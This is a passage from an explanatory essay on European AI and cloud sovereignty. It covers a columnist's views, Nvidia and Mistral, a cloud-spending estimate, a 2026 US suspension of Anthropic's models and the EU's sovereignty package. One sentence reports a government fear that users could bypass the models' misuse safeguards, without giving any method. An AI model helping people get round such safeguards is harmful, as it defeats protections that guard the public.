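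Regulation and severance pay seem to have little to do with this. The founders left H Company voluntarily, and at least one of them now works for an American company while still in Paris. Two of Mistral's founders moved in the other direction, from Meta. Laurent complained as early as 2019 that Google and Facebook were draining Europe's talent, and H Company's case supports that complaint better than it supports Coste's argument.

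### The €109 billion pledge

In February 2025, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI at an international AI summit in Paris. According to UnHerd (2025), the government had identified 35 sites for data centres, and Macron declared France "back in the AI race". GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez faire* describes the summit as a turn away from strict regulation, because Macron called for simpler rules and faster development.

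It is unclear how much of the €109 billion investors have spent, or how many of the 35 sites have working data centres. A pledge is a statement of intent, and identifying a site comes well before building the data centre and installing the chips. Mensch complained to parliament about energy and administration 15 months after the summit, which suggests that France had not yet removed those obstacles. In July 2026 the government was also backing an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing centre.

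### What Laurent has written about French AI companies

Laurent's only known signed column on Mistral, from September 2025, covers ASML's investment in the company, and its freely available opening is mostly about ASML. Laurent has no known signed column on the Microsoft deal. Laurent writes that the investment let ASML "sprinkle the pixie dust of AI" on itself while its shares were stagnating. ASML has no competitor in the most advanced chipmaking machines, but trade barriers and cautious customers were hurting its market. In the Indian reprint, Laurent adds that Mistral's models could speed up ASML's research, reduce manufacturing flaws and keep customers' machines running for longer. These benefits match the aims ASML (2025) gave in its announcement. These passages present the deal as good for ASML but don't show whether Laurent thinks Mistral can catch up with OpenAI.

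Laurent has been clearer that Europe should build on what it already does well. In the May 2024 column on Europe's new centres of power, Laurent called for countries to pool more money at EU level to sustain places such as Veldhoven, the Dutch town where ASML is based.

In one more signed column after the ASML piece, *AI Bubble Has Sucked in France and Germany, Too* (6 November 2025), Laurent (2025) called Europe a possible "AI laggard" but pointed out that some of its oldest industrial companies were profiting from the boom. Land, labour and electricity were running short in the AI race, which helped Legrand and Schneider Electric, two French makers of electrical equipment that date from the 1800s. Data centres need their products wherever the AI models were developed. On Coste's account, companies of this kind are better at gradual improvement than at radical invention.

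## What does Laurent count as real tech sovereignty?

In the June 2025 column on Nvidia, Laurent argued that real tech sovereignty takes more than a European data centre full of American chips. Europe would also need suppliers it could switch to, including makers of "good enough" chips, and the research money, finance and customers to support them. Events in 2026 mostly support the worry behind this argument, although the shock came from AI models and Laurent had worried more about chips.

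### Nvidia's sales pitch

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was touring European capitals that month to sell "sovereign" AI, by which he meant data centres within a country's own borders. According to Nvidia's own account, Caulfield's *NVIDIA CEO Drops the Blueprint for Europe's AI Boom*, Huang told a Paris audience that Europe was building AI as well as adopting it. Laurent found it ironic that governments trying to escape dominant foreign companies were buying from an American one with an 80% market share.

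In the full column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives, Laurent writes that export controls had cost Nvidia $15 billion in Chinese sales, and that Bloomberg's analysts thought sovereign AI projects around the world could bring it $10 billion to $15 billion a year. Huang also expected Europe's computing capacity to grow tenfold in two years. Laurent cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Europe then had 4.8% of the world's AI compute. Tenfold growth would raise that share only if capacity elsewhere grew more slowly.

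Laurent had seen something similar in cloud computing. France and Germany once backed a sovereign cloud (he probably means their Gaia-X project of 2020) to protect data from American and Chinese law, but in 2025 American companies still supplied about 70% of Europe's cloud services. Some Danish municipalities were leaving Microsoft, but the German military had signed a cloud deal with Google. Laurent's best example is web search. Several European alternatives to Google still depended on an American product, Microsoft's Bing, and failed when Bing did in 2024.

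Speakers on the conference panel that Laurent moderated compared AI sovereignty to a national airline, arguing that the flag and the operations matter but who built the aircraft hardly does. Laurent replies in the column that airlines may be so relaxed because Airbus exists, which is the nearest he comes to defining sovereignty. An airline that falls out with Boeing can order from Airbus, but a data centre has no comparable European alternative to Nvidia, whose main rivals are also American.

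Laurent also cites a warning from the Amsterdam researcher Leevi Saari that Europe has already suffered from neglecting its dependence on Russian gas and Chinese exports. Laurent calls Nvidia's offer "sovereignty-as-a-service", an expensive appearance of autonomy. Nathan Benaich (2025), an investor whom Laurent cites, writes in *'Sovereign AI' is political branding* that the reality is closer to digital colonialism. His example is a $20 billion project in the United Arab Emirates that relies entirely on American chips, software and infrastructure.

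### What does the Mistral deal secure?

France's position is better than that. In June 2025 Nvidia and Mistral announced a cloud platform with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *Europe Seeks AI Independence to Avoid Tech 'Colony'* (2025) describes the deal as a plan for France's largest data centres. The deal leaves France dependent on the United States for only some layers of the service.

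| Layer | Who controls it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, subject to US export law | Washington could block new chips |
| Data centre and cloud | Mistral | It needs Nvidia's software and replacement parts |
| Models | Mistral, for its own models | They may fall further behind the best American ones |
| Legal jurisdiction | Mainly France and the EU, for Mistral's direct customers | An American company that rents the capacity is still subject to US law |

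Laurent is right that the chips are the weakest layer. Data centres have to update or replace them every few years, so the dependence continues. But he gives too little weight to the fact that the 18,000 chips already installed would keep working if the United States stopped exporting them. Mistral could probably run them for years while it looked for other suppliers.

Laurent sees more of a European supply chain in Mistral's engineers and open models. A customer who has downloaded an open model can keep using it even if its maker goes out of business or a government objects. The customer still needs chips to run it.

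The column mentions the legal layer only in passing, but it is the main reason to prefer a French operator to an American one with identical chips. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data that a US company controls, even if the company stores it abroad. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect foreigners' communications through American providers. Critics quoted by Lawfare, a legal and security site, point out that a provider's promise to keep data in Europe can't override these laws. Microsoft now rents some of Mistral's capacity, and its customers there probably gain little legal protection from using a French data centre.

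Henri d'Agrain, who heads Cigref, an association of large French companies and public bodies that buy digital services, raised the same legal problem before a parliamentary inquiry. He also called the term "sovereign cloud" a form of intellectual laziness, since only a state can be sovereign (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 36*, 2026). He thinks companies should aim for resilience instead, starting by identifying which suppliers they could not do without. He puts infrastructure at about 80% of the full cost of AI and models at 20%, so he rejects the idea that Europe could give up on the cloud and still compete in AI. If that split is roughly right, Laurent was sensible to worry more about hardware than about models.

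### The $264 billion figure

*A US Tech Detox Offers a $264 Billion Opportunity for the EU*, a Bloomberg text probably from early 2026, makes a similar argument. It criticizes politicians for preferring to pick winners over building a healthy technology sector. It also describes a proposal by the entrepreneur Gilles Babinet, who wants Europe's large public sector to set rules for open-source software that works across suppliers, instead of paying for copies of American tools. Like the Nvidia column, it uses the phrase "sovereignty-as-a-service" and mentions the researcher Saari. However, the text circulates without a byline, and these overlaps don't prove that Laurent wrote it, so it can't count as evidence of his views.

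The figure in the column's title is wrong. The column says the EU spends $264 billion a year on US cloud services alone, and credits the consultancy Asterès. But Asterès' *La Dépendance technologique aux softwares & cloud services américains* (2025), a study for Cigref, gives the figure as €264 billion, or about $300 billion. That amount also includes software, covers only purchases by companies, and measures something narrower than spending.

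Asterès interviewed the IT directors of six large French companies, who spent about 2.2% of revenue on cloud services and software. It assumed that small companies spend half that share, and scaled the French total up to the EU in proportion to GDP. The rest is multiplication:

- EU companies spend about €400 billion a year on cloud services and software.
- About 83% of this goes to American suppliers, or €330 billion.
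- About 80% of that pays for work done in the United States, which gives €264 billion.

Asterès considers the 80% figure the least certain step in its estimate. It checked its total against other estimates of the European market, which range from €300 billion to €550 billion. Applying the same two percentages to that range gives about €200 billion to €365 billion. The study therefore supports an estimate of a few hundred billion euros, but not a figure as exact as €264 billion.

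Even the study's sponsor has misquoted it. D'Agrain told the inquiry that European companies spend €264 billion a year with American suppliers, but the study's figure is €330 billion. On its page for *EuroCommons*, a scheme to help organisations move to open-source software together, the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts describes the €264 billion as spending on all "non-European" digital technology.

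Even in the study's most ambitious scenario, Europe produces only 15% of these services itself by 2035, or about €40 billion at today's level of purchases. Asterès estimates that this would create 463,000 jobs.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A year after the Nvidia column, the US government showed how quickly it could cut off an AI model. Its order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban included its own foreign employees. To comply, the company switched both models off for everyone, but its other models stayed available.

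The government feared that users could bypass the safeguards against misuse. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

The US Commerce Department restored access in stages. In a letter dated 26 June, it cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these commitments or circumstances change (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts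 restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

Some Europeans called this a "kill switch". Nolan (2026) wrote in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* that it had confirmed some of Europe's worst fears. In practice, Europe lost little. *What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*, in AI Frontiers, correctly predicted a settlement, partly because the order also affected foreign staff whom American labs need to develop their models.

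The precedent set by the ban matters more than its 19-day length. Three days into the ban, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) described it as a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. The settlement supports this view, because European customers' access now depends partly on an agreement between an American company and the US government. OpenAI also limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners that month, at the US government's request.

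Laurent is not known to have written a signed column about the restriction. The restriction clearly supports his warning about dependence, but it affected models, the layer where he had thought Europe was strongest. It also makes the Mistral deal look better than he suggested. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours, whereas a similar order against Nvidia would have stopped new deliveries but left Mistral's installed chips running.

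### The Tech Sovereignty Package

The EU announced its own plans on 3 June, nine days before the American order. The package includes the chips law, the open-source strategy, the cloud law (formally the Cloud and AI Development Act) and a roadmap for digital technology and AI in the energy sector, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026). Laurent has no known signed column on the package either.

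Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) puts the investment targets at €200 billion for data centres by 2036 and a further €120 billion for chips. Cloud services, AI and gigafactories together would get €100 billion, and open-source software €2 billion over seven years. Most of these are sums the Commission still hopes to attract. The chip target fits Laurent's call for alternatives to Nvidia, but the data centre target could work against it, since at present much of that money would probably go to Nvidia.

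Laurent also wanted more demand from European customers, and the proposed cloud law might provide some. It would define four levels of assurance for cloud services and reserve some government contracts for European providers. But Zuzanna Warso and Kristina Irion conclude in Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the law is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help open-source and interoperable European services grow. They object that the Commission treats dependence on foreign providers as an information security issue. An official who follows that logic will check whether a service is safe enough for a particular agency, but has no reason to ask whether buying it would help a new supplier grow.

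None of the cloud measures are law yet. Members of the European Parliament presented a report on the proposal on 11 November, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). A week later, the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) still listed it as legislation in progress. Several EU stakeholders support the proposal, while others, mostly from outside the EU, call it discriminatory.

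### Protection, compute and American models

The American think tank ITIF, in *The Case Against the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026), thinks the EU is trying to solve the wrong problem. It accepts that Europe depends on US technology but blames Europe's economic weakness on poor productivity growth. ITIF expects protection to slow the adoption of digital tools without creating European champions. The point about adoption is convincing, because a company that has to use a worse or more expensive cloud service will usually be less productive. Laurent's scepticism about relying on Atos for sovereignty suggests that he would partly agree with the point about champions.

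Dependence also has economic costs. D'Agrain told the inquiry that prices for business software and cloud services were rising by about 9% a year, roughly three times what Cigref considers normal, and that customers often can't leave because switching suppliers is a major project. Cigref represents the buyers and has an interest in lower prices. Still, a customer with no alternative is in a weak position if the supplier raises prices or the US government restricts access.

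The Centre for European Reform frames the choice more usefully in *Should the EU's Tech Sovereignty Package make Europe richer or safer?* (2026). Wealth and safety can conflict, and the package doesn't settle which comes first. A government could, for example, accept slower or more expensive European services for defence and health records and buy American ones for routine work. That would be close to Laurent's idea of "good enough" alternatives, which are meant to spread risk without having to match Nvidia's best chips.

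Others think Europe's greatest need is far more compute. In the fictional scenario *Europe 2031*, which a group of AI experts published on 11 June 2026, Europe fails to invest on an American or Chinese scale and the EU is close to collapse within five years. Caudron rejects the conclusion that Europe must join this race and would rather have the most useful models than the most powerful. Laurent's objection to Nvidia's pitch also applies here, because more data centres with the same supplier's chips would give Europe more capacity without making it easier to switch suppliers. But without its own data centres, Europe would have to rent them from American companies and lose the legal protection that a European operator offers.

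The economist Cristina Caffarra sees the eagerness for American models as the danger. In *'Middle Power Leverage' is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects that under the *Europe 2031* argument, Europe would give almost anything for access to them, including energy and permitting incentives for the big American cloud companies. She also thinks it dangerous to assume that Europe can thrive by building these models into its factories. Laurent counts the continent's car and industrial base among its advantages in AI, but in the Nvidia column he doesn't consider whose models those factories would come to depend on.
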